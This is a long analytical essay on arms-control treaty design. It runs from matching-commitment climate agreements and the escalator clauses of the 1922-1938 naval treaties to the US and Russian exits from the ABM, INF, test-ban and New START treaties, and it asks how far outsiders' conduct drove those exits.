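A treaty can adjust obligations gradually instead of ending them all when participation falls below some number. Each state can, for example, promise some cuts unconditionally and further cuts in proportion to its partner's. If a unit of cuts costs the country making it 1 and gives each of two countries 0.6, neither will cut alone. But if the second country promises to match the first country's cuts one for one, a unit cut by the first produces two units in total, and the first country gains 1.2 at a cost of 1.

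*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) proves that matching promises can work for two countries with different costs and benefits. In the model, both countries choose to make such promises, total emissions fall, and both end up better off than without an agreement. The proof assumes that countries keep to the matching rates they announce, and it does not extend to three or more countries. One-for-one matching also means that when a country makes one fewer unit of unconditional cuts, its partner makes one fewer unit of matching cuts, so total cuts fall by two units.

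Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed a rule for any number of states that meet repeatedly. Each state has a target, and its duty in the next period depends on how far everyone fell short in the last one:

new duty = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose three states each have a target of 10 and the factor is 1.5. In the first year, one delivers only 6. Its shortfall is 4 and the average shortfall is 4/3, so its duty for the second year is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 4/3) = 14. The other two owe 8 each, so the total is still 30. If all three meet these duties, each owes 10 again in the third year.

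Keeping the total constant solves the problem with the threshold of ten, where the nine would have hurt themselves by carrying out their threat. The two compliant states now do less while the offender does more, so they have no reason to forgive it. Heitzig and colleagues contrast this with Kyoto's penalty, which added 1.3 times a state's shortfall to its later obligations but did not reduce anyone else's. Kyoto's penalty would push total cuts above the best level, so all the states might agree to relax them. A state that never made up its shortfall would also escape punishment.

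Under the proposed rule, isolated mistakes fade quickly because each state is judged against its latest duty. Repeated lapses grow. Suppose the offender continues to deliver 6 every year:

| Year | Offender owes | Offender delivers | Each of the others delivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 4 | 14 |

The offender's cuts are only 4 below its original target each year, but by the fourth year the total is 16 below the original goal. Heitzig and colleagues prove that this prospect deters any state or group of states from falling short if the factor is large enough. When all states benefit equally, a factor of 1.5 is enough if they value next year's gains at more than two-thirds of this year's.

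The proof assumes that everyone can observe each state's performance, that an additional cut costs every state the same (as it would if they traded emission permits), and that the losses from failed cooperation can grow without limit. If those losses have a ceiling, the rule may not deter an offender willing to bear them.

The rule was designed for parties that have accepted a target, so the formula leaves out holdouts, which have none. If the parties assigned a target to a holdout and it didn't comply, the holdout would behave like the offender in the table, and the parties would weaken their own limits every year. The escalator clauses in the interwar naval treaties carried a similar risk.

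Violations of arms limits can also be harder to correct than violations of pollution limits. A state that emits too much this year can make up for it with deeper cuts next year, but a state that breaks a test ban keeps what it learned from the explosion, even if it never tests again.

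## What happened to the naval limits of 1922 to 1938?

On February 6, 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Two more naval treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, both contained escalator clauses, which governments used in 1936 and 1938. Their published telegrams show how much they knew about the outsider they feared and how they chose the reasons they gave.

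### The Washington Treaty and its shared exit

Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) contains the text of the Washington Treaty, which set separate limits on each party's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
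|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The American tonnage total therefore allowed 15 ships of the largest size, and the Japanese total allowed nine. The parties also agreed to scrap many existing ships and, with some exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications in many of their Pacific territories, which made it harder for an American or British fleet to fight near Japan. One article barred a party's shipyards from building an outsider any warship larger than the parties themselves could have, and another barred the parties from selling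 or giving their warships to a foreign navy.

Japan had wanted more than 60 percent from the start. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* quotes a press report from the conference in which Admiral Kato, the navy minister, asked for a share "slightly greater than 60 percent."

Article XXIII let any party end the treaty for all five with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. This was in effect a membership floor of five out of five. Such a floor can deter a party from leaving if it values its rivals' restraint, but it is much less likely to deter one that objects to its own place in the treaty.

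Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels." Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Japan left because of its own terms under the treaty. No outsider was gaining on it, since the treaty already bound the other leading navies.

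Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, guessed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan would avoid an arms race and seek a compromise once the United States had built its navy up to the treaty limits. Japan already spent about 47 percent of its budget on its army and navy, and its national debt was nearly as large as a year's national income. Grew advised keeping the ratio "regardless of cost" after the treaty expired. But Japan did not compromise. At the next naval conference in London, it demanded a common upper limit for every navy, and it walked out on January 15, 1936, when the others refused.

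The two years' notice at least gave the other parties time to act, unlike North Korea's one day in 2003. By March 1936 three of the five parties had signed a replacement, which was due to take effect the day after the old treaty ended. It took effect late, partly because France put off ratifying it.

### How the 1930 escalator clause worked

The Washington Treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their total tonnage, and it had not limited submarines. Part III of the 1930 London treaty set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. France and Italy could still build as many of these ships as they liked. This was a particular problem for Britain, which had to defend its routes through the Mediterranean. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) traced the escalator method to the French and Italian refusal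 and the resulting risk of a Mediterranean conflict.

The escalator was Article 21, whose text is in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive of newspapers and official papers. It worked as follows:

1. A state outside Part III builds new warships.
2. A party decides that this construction materially affects its national security.
3. It tells the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needs, in which category of ship, and why. It may then go ahead without their approval.
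4. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same category.
5. All three consult through their diplomats.

Suppose France built more destroyers and Britain responded by raising its own limit of 150,000 tons by 10 percent, or 15,000 tons. The United States could then add 15,000 tons as well, and Japan, whose allowance was about 70 percent of Britain's, could add about 10,500. The ratio among the three would stay the same, but their combined limit would rise by about 40,500 tons to meet a threat that concerned only one of them. Britain might worry more about Japan's added tonnage than about France's.

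### Keeping old ships in 1936

All three parties to the 1930 treaty used Article 21 in its last months. The treaty limited the totals they could have on December 31, 1936, the day it expired. As that date approached, each government faced having to scrap old but usable ships to meet a limit that would no longer apply the next day.

Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers and hoped to arrange this through friendly negotiation. Hull replied in June, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, that the United States would prefer Britain to invoke Article 21, and he reserved the American right to a proportionate share. Britain invoked the article on July 15, as the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* records, and in August the United States announced that it would use its own right to an increase.

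Japan was entitled to about 28,000 tons in return but did not have enough old destroyers to reach that figure. According to a news report in Papers Past, it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines instead. Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the category the first party named, and Britain had named destroyers. The U.S. State Department therefore objected that Japan had no legal right to the extra submarines unless it invoked the article itself.

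In December Japan agreed to invoke Article 21 to keep its submarines. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply, which accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security required them, as long as it used that article. Britain then invoked the article a second time to keep five old cruisers. Japan responded by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*, and the United States claimed its share of both cruisers and submarines. These last notes passed between December 24 and 30.

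The article's main condition was new construction by a state outside Part III, but neither Britain nor Japan cited any when they gave their reasons in December. Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament of the "deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, 1936). Japan cited the needs of national defense "in the present international situation." The United States insisted on the correct procedure but not on that condition. All three governments could keep more ships this way, so none had much reason to complain.

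Little harm came of this, because the treaty had only days left. Hoare told Parliament that keeping the cruisers might affect what other navies scrapped, but not what they built. Even so, the episode shows a risk of escalator clauses. The other parties are supposed to check whether a party has good grounds for exceeding a limit, but they may not check carefully when agreeing gives each of them the same freedom.

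### The safeguards in the 1936 treaty

With Japan gone and Italy not yet willing to sign, the United States, Britain and France concluded a much weaker treaty in March 1936. It limited only the size and guns of individual ships, with no national totals or ratio. The parties also promised to give each other four months' warning, with technical details, before starting a new ship. U.S. State Department papers show that President Franklin Roosevelt had hoped to keep the old tonnage limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them.

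The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, available in full on NavWeaps, was to last until the end of 1942. It contains no withdrawal article, and the parties relied on safeguards instead.

| Article | What triggers it | What the parties may do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A party to the Washington Treaty fails to accept a 14-inch gun limit by April 1, 1937, at the latest | Mount 16-inch guns on battleships | None |
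| 6 | A party believes that another state's cruisers materially affect its security | Build cruisers that the treaty otherwise bans, up to 10,000 tons | The usual four months' warning |
| 24 | A party is at war and believes its naval needs have changed | Suspend any obligation | None for that party |
| 25 | An outsider authorizes, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits as far as national security requires | Three months |
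| 26 | A party believes that some other change materially affects its security | Change its building program for that year | Three months |

Article 4 took effect first. Britain pressed Japan early in 1937 to accept the 14-inch gun limit. Japan did not accept by the deadline, so the limit rose to 16 inches without anyone having to find out what guns Japan was making. Article 25 was harder to use because it depended on what an outsider was doing in its shipyards. A party could judge for itself how far to exceed the limits, but only after an outsider had authorized or acquired an oversized ship.

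### Japan's silence as a trigger

On February 5, 1938, the three governments sent notes to Tokyo about reports that Japan was building, or meant to build, battleships above 35,000 tons. Britain asked for a reply by February 20. According to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain said that without satisfactory assurances it would be "compelled to assume" the reports were true and would resume its full liberty of action.

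Japan refused a week later. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan complained that the notes accused it of violating treaties it had never signed. It offered to discuss limits on the total size of navies, but saw no logic in assuming that it was building oversized ships merely because it would not describe them. It also warned that it would have to change its own plans if the other powers built more.

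The point about logic had some force, because a government may have several reasons to keep quiet. Suppose that before the notes there was an even chance that Japan was exceeding 35,000 tons, and that it would certainly refuse to answer if it was. If a compliant Japan would have refused one time in ten, its refusal would raise the chance of oversized ships to about 91 percent. But Japan's navy had a policy of secrecy long before the notes. In December 1936, a U.S. State Department telegram from Tokyo reported that the navy intended to "preserve its secrets concerning naval construction." If a compliant Japan would have refused six times in ten, its refusal would raise the chance to only about 63 percent.

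*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting at which the French representative said his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building oversized ships. He asked Britain and the United States to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the navies of countries that still observed it. British officials disclosed at the same meeting that Japan's ambassador had asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had built no oversized ships and did not intend to, give figures for its largest ships and guns, and warn of any change, but the ambassador's approach led to nothing.

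The American government also doubted the evidence but drew the opposite conclusion. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on March 8 that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that an outsider had exceeded the limits. He still wrote that the United States wished to invoke the escalator clause for battleships and wanted no new upper limit. He argued that Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security.

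This argument suited Article 26, which covered any change of circumstances that a party thought important. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, still considered that article legally safer. But on a plain reading, Article 26 allowed a party to change only its yearly program, and the United States wanted bigger ships, so it agreed to use Article 25 and proposed wording to cover the gap in the evidence. Because Japan would not disclose its plans, the parties had "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Hull added that if the talks dragged on, the United States might act alone.

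### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Once the parties had given notice under Article 25, they had three months to agree on how far to exceed the old limit. If they failed, each could build ships of any size.

The talks opened in London on April 12. Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Britain thought even a high limit better than none. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and would soon have to tell both what it planned to build. France feared that without a limit, the other naval powers of continental Europe would build more battleships and other warships.

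In May the United States offered 45,000 tons and said it would go no lower. Hull explained that the figure came from a study of American needs, and that the United States had agreed to an upper limit largely because of the British arguments. If the others would not accept 45,000, each power could keep complete freedom. The United States was in a strong position because the three-month rule gave it what it had originally wanted if the talks failed. If the treaty had provided a modest increase as the fallback, say to 40,000 tons, Britain and France would have had more room to bargain.

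The three governments signed a protocol on June 30 that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun. It took effect the same day, without waiting for ratification. In Hansard (1938), Duff Cooper, by then the minister for the navy, said the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on. Britain would build no ship above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same. France planned to stay at 35,000 unless a European country other than Britain went higher, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on June 30, and the Soviet Union did so in July.

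Japan was building much larger ships than the reports suggested. It laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and a sister ship, the *Musashi*, in March 1938. Each would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns. The reports that reached Parliament and the press early in 1938 gave figures of 43,000 or 46,000 tons. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo had come closer in 1936, when they expected at least one ship of up to 50,000 tons. The three governments were right to suspect Japan, although they could not prove it. Their new limit still left their own ships at least 15,000 tons lighter than Japan's, with smaller guns.

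### Did the escalator save the treaty or loosen it?

The telegrams give more support to the view that the escalator clause kept a shrinking group of parties together and prevented unrestricted building than to the view that it turned a suspicion into higher limits for everyone. The United States was ready to act alone and at first wanted no limit, so it would almost certainly have built larger battleships with or without Article 25. The obligation to consult gave Britain and France three months to argue for an upper limit, and they got one. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that the group even grew slightly when Italy joined the protocol in December 1938.

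The escalator clause did not start Japan's program either, since Japan had laid down the *Yamato* three months before it received the notes. Japan's warning that it might have to build more in response was therefore a poor explanation of why it was building.

The second view is more persuasive about Europe. Fear of Japanese ships in the Pacific raised the limit for Germany, which was a far more immediate danger to France than Japan was. Germany was already building the *Bismarck*, a battleship of about 41,000 tons that it declared as 35,000. Under its new protocol with Britain, it could lawfully start others of that size. France had warned in March that the first departure from the treaty would affect the parties that kept to it. A limit that rose only in the Pacific might have avoided this, though ships can move between oceans and Britain had to defend both.

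It is hard to say how much the new limit would have restrained the parties, because war began in Europe fourteen months later and Article 24 allowed any party at war to suspend its obligations. The 45,000-ton limit also required little sacrifice from the United States, which had chosen the figure to fit its own plans. It restrained Britain and France even less, since both meant to build smaller ships.

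### Could any clause have kept Japan in?

Japan wanted a larger share of naval tonnage, which an escalator clause could not have given it. Under Article 21 of the 1930 London treaty, the parties increased their tonnage in proportion, so Japan would have had more ships but no better ratio. The right to call a conference under Article XXI of the Washington Treaty would not have helped either, because any change needed the agreement of all the parties and the others had already refused parity. The 1930 treaty conceded Japan about 70 percent of Britain's destroyer tonnage, compared with 60 percent in battleships, but Japan still demanded equality four years later.

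Parity in capital ships would have raised Japan's total by 210,000 tons, enough for six more battleships of the largest size. The defensive case for parity was weak. The *New York Times* correspondent in Washington, quoted in Papers Past, wrote in February 1938 that experts on both sides agreed that neither Japan nor the United States could successfully attack the other at the existing ratio. The ban on new Pacific bases also protected Japan, which gave up both protections when it ended the treaty. Britain proposed renewing the ban in 1936, but the United States declined.

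The same correspondent thought that the United States and Britain might have accepted a common upper limit in principle if they could be sure that Japan would not rush to reach it while they built nothing. Japan would have had formal equality while the others kept their lead in practice. But this bargain had a commitment problem, because Japan would have gained the right to build up to parity at once in return for a promise not to use it. Grew thought that Japan's armed forces might override its government, so he would not have trusted such a promise even from a sincere prime minister.

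## How far did outsiders' conduct drive exits from nuclear treaties?

Japan abandoned the naval treaties because it resented its rank in them. Governments that have ended nuclear limits since 2001 have more often blamed a state the treaty did not bind. American officials cited North Korea and Iran when the United States left a treaty on missile defense in 2002. They cited China, among other reasons, when the United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and when it let the last limits on long-range nuclear weapons lapse in 2026.

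An outsider's conduct caused an exit if the government would have stayed had the outsider stood still. If the government would have left anyway, the outsider was only a justification. Official statements cannot settle the matter, because a supreme-interests clause obliges a departing state to cite extraordinary events, and a government that simply dislikes a treaty has to find some. What the government did before and after leaving is better evidence. If the outsider was the cause:

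- The decision should follow gains by the outsider, and not just a change of leadership at home.
- The treaty should have blocked a useful answer to the outsider, with no permitted weapon that would do nearly as well.
- The government should have tried to adapt the treaty first, or welcomed offers that kept the other party restrained.
- Once free, the government should have built what it said it needed.

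### The ABM Treaty and North Korea's missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Under a 1974 protocol, each could protect only one site, with at most 100 interceptors. The two governments reasoned that neither would strike first if it could not block the retaliation, and that neither would need more missiles if it had no defenses to overcome.

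President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States argued that "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz gave North Korea and Iran as examples the following June in an article included in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002).

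Neither country was a holdout in the usual sense, because neither was building the missile defenses that the treaty limited. Both were building the offensive missiles that such defenses are meant to stop. An outsider can therefore put pressure on a treaty limit without doing anything it forbids.

The timing partly supports the American explanation. The United States began to focus on a national missile defense in the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002), and North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to persuade Russia to modify the treaty, but Russia refused. Bush, who took office in 2001, was less attached to the treaty and called it one of the "last vestiges" of the Cold War. He also cited the September 11 attacks, but they are weaker support because missile interceptors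 could not have stopped hijacked airliners.

Leaving the ABM Treaty had also become much less risky by 2001. The United States mentioned the Soviet Union's disappearance and its own new cooperative relations with Russia in its withdrawal note before it mentioned any missile. A president who left in 1985 would have risked an arms race with a hostile superpower. By 2001 Russia could not easily afford one, so a modest threat from elsewhere was enough to persuade the United States to leave.

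The United States' later actions fit its stated reason for withdrawing well. Wolfowitz announced that work would begin the next day on silos for interceptors in Alaska, and that the navy was testing an interceptor at sea that week. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. That number could not stop a Russian attack, but it makes sense as a defense against North Korea, which first tested a missile able to reach the American mainland that year.

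The United States therefore left about fifteen years before the main threat it cited had fully arrived. The exit was preventive, because a defense takes years to build. That fits awkwardly with a clause about events that "have jeopardized" a state's supreme interests, which may be why Ahlström found the American reasons unpersuasive. Those reasons could still have been sincere, even if they were legally weak.

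### Was Russia's reply a cascade?

Russia had warned that the whole framework of offensive arms control depended on the ABM Treaty. On June 14, 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993. The treaty would have limited each to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based long-range missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Such missiles give both sides a reason to fire first, because one incoming warhead can destroy a missile carrying several.

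Russia had announced in advance that it linked START II to the ABM Treaty. Its parliament's ratification bill, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the "extraordinary events" that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Russia then left START II within a day of the American exit, as in a cascade.

But START II had never entered into force. Russia had made that conditional on American approval of a 1997 package of agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty, and the United States never approved the package. In June 2002, Russia gave up only its interim duty as a signatory. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier, Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed a new treaty with a lower ceiling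 of 2,200 warheads.

Russia also had its own reasons for leaving START II. It kept more of its warheads on multiple-warhead missiles than the United States did, so under the treaty it would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to match the United States. Many Russian politicians disliked the treaty and came to value it mainly as leverage to save the ABM Treaty. The leverage failed because the Bush administration did not much mind losing START II.

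Putin's first reaction had been mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defenses. The Arms Control Association suggested that Russia was also calm because it did not expect a national missile defense soon.

The declaration on START II was thus close to a formality, though it ended the prospect of a ban on multiple warheads. A more serious reaction came years later, in March 2018, when Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and said Russia had worked on them since the United States left the ABM Treaty. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but a country worried about missile defenses would want weapons like these.

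### Russia's complaints about the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries scrapped 2,692 missiles. China, Iran, India, Pakistan and North Korea could still build as many of the banned missiles as they liked.

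Russia was the first to object to this. From 2005 its officials complained that the treaty denied Russia weapons that its neighbors were acquiring. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, Putin listed six countries that had such missiles and protested that only Russia and the United States had renounced them. He did not mention China, which also had them. In October he pressed visiting American ministers to bring other countries into the treaty.

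The two governments then tried to widen the ban. In the U.S. State Department's *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement* (2007), presented at the United Nations on October 25, they called on other countries to discuss giving it "a global character," as Oneindia (2007) reported. No country gave up its missiles in response. The United States and Russia had little to offer in return, since they had already destroyed their own missiles covered by the ban. China also had a great deal to lose by joining. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China joined it.

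Russia also had other grievances. In 2007 Russian generals linked their threats to leave to American plans for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic, which the ABM Treaty would have prevented. That year Russia also stopped implementing the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. If the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 set off anything like a cascade, it may have done so through these defenses rather than through START II.

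### A breach by Russia, or growth by China?

While Russia was complaining in public, it was also developing a forbidden missile in secret, according to American intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the case. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had begun work on the missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It disguised the program by splitting the tests:

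1. Russia flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft.
2. It flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher.
3. Together the tests gave it a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

The United States noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced its finding in July 2014. Russia eventually admitted that the missile existed but said that its longest flight from a Russian test range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, arguing that missile-defense launchers in eastern Europe could fire offensive cruise missiles.

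Russia could have left the treaty lawfully with six months' notice, citing its neighbors' missiles. It probably chose to break the treaty in secret because an open exit would have freed the United States to put similar missiles back in Europe. Outsiders' missiles may have helped cause the breach, but they do not explain why Russia stayed in the treaty while breaking it.

President Donald Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He complained that Russia had violated the treaty for years, and said it was "unacceptable" for the United States to observe its limits if Russia and China did not. The White House put more weight on Russia in the fact sheet that accompanied the formal decision. It demanded that Russia destroy the missiles that violated the treaty, and added that China and Iran, "which are not parties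 to the Treaty," each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges. It gave no source for either country's total. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and it ended on August 2.

American officials had a legal reason to emphasize Russia, because a party's breach can justify suspending a treaty and an outsider's growth normally cannot. The breach was also easier to explain to allies. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the European Union, Germany and Japan all criticized Trump's October announcement. After giving Russia 60 more days to comply, the White House could claim their support by February.

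Neither Russia's nor China's conduct clearly explains the timing of the US withdrawal. The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after announcing Russia's breach, and for even longer while China's missile force grew. In December 2017, the Trump administration still had a plan to save the treaty through diplomacy and sanctions. By the time Trump abandoned it, he had a new national security adviser, John Bolton, a longtime critic of the treaty. Reif saw Bolton's influence in the speed of the decision.

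Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, said in early 2017 that the breach would not give Russia a "significant military advantage," though he feared it could undermine other agreements.

The critics' best argument against the China explanation was that the United States could already answer China with cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. The argument is largely right about those missiles' range. But ground launchers are cheaper than ships, can be hidden on land, and would free ships and aircraft for other work. They are useful only if an ally near China will host them, and in 2018 none had offered.

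Later events strengthened the case that China influenced the US withdrawal. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended. In April 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, close enough for them to reach the Chinese coast. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

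### Russia's reversal on the test ban

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Russia ratified it in 2000, but on November 2, 2023, Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, after the two houses of parliament had approved it by 415 to 0 and 156 to 0. He complained that the United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and he called for a "tit-for-tat response" (Kuramitsu 2023, *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

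When Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, it complained, accurately, that the United States had not ratified the treaty. But the U.S. Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999, and Russia had ratified it the following year anyway. What had changed by 2023 was the relationship between the two countries, which Russia's war in Ukraine had made much worse.

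Russia also kept nearly everything of practical importance. It remained a signatory, kept its 30 monitoring stations open and said it would test only if the United States did so first. If Russia had felt disadvantaged by American freedom to test, it would have wanted the same freedom, but it took only the same legal status.

The moratorium itself came into doubt in October 2025, when Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights.

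If he meant explosions, testing on an "equal basis" required another country to be conducting them. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. American officials described a blast equal to 10 tons of explosive, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. They said China had "decoupled" the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. Singh reported in *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) that China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" American tests. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

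Even if China did conduct the test, that is a poor reason for the United States to resume testing. The United States has carried out more than a thousand nuclear explosions and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a general return to testing. A government worried mainly about China would want better detection. The United States has also pursued this, setting off a chemical explosion in Nevada on September 30, 2026, to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests.

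By October 2026, a year after Trump's order, no country was openly violating the ban. The treaty had gained a 179th ratification, Kommersant reported, but American officials had become more hostile to it. The U.S. mission to the UN said the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against testing. At an event in New York on October 8, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated the accusation against China and an older one against Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had also been quietly discussing the alleged test. CNN reported that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, though Chinese officials denied proposing them.

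Russia has promised to test if the United States does, and Trump has promised to match what others do. A single nuclear explosion could therefore lead both governments to resume testing, as could an ambiguous tremor that one of them took for an explosion. Russia's Foreign Ministry already describes Trump's order as a direct threat to the testing moratorium, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT.

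### New START and the demand to include China

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries extended it in 2021 for five years, the only extension its terms allowed.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. Putin blamed American support for Ukraine and said that before Russia returned to discussing the treaty, it would need to know how British and French nuclear weapons would be counted. No nuclear limit between Washington and Moscow had covered those arsenals since 1972, so they can hardly explain a decision made almost a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own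 data in return.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires," and suggested that "a couple of other players" should join a better agreement (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The treaty ended on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century.

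American officials gave several reasons. Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said that it was "being grossly violated," according to DW. The day after it expired, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno complained that it left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons. His priorities for a new agreement were to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the novel ones, and to address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that China responded that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two larger powers should cut first.

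The concern about China has a real basis. The Defense Department put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China deployed 1,000 while Russia and the United States each stayed at 1,550, the United States would face 2,550 warheads. Chadefaux described this problem, in which a state hesitates to accept limits with one rival because of another. How much it matters depends on what deters an attack. A country that wants to match both rivals combined would need more weapons, but one that wants only to be sure it can retaliate might not. Trump himself said in November 2026 that "you only need about ten."

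The growth of China's arsenal is a much weaker reason for refusing Putin's offer. The Pentagon's figures imply about 70 more Chinese warheads a year, so another year of restraint would have changed the balance with China very little while keeping Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2026) that the United States could have accepted the limits for a year while seeking a deal with China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both countries began doing so.

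The United States did not seem in a hurry to negotiate with China either. When New START expired, there was no sign that Trump's team had proposed arms control talks to China since returning to office, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. Trump had even said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

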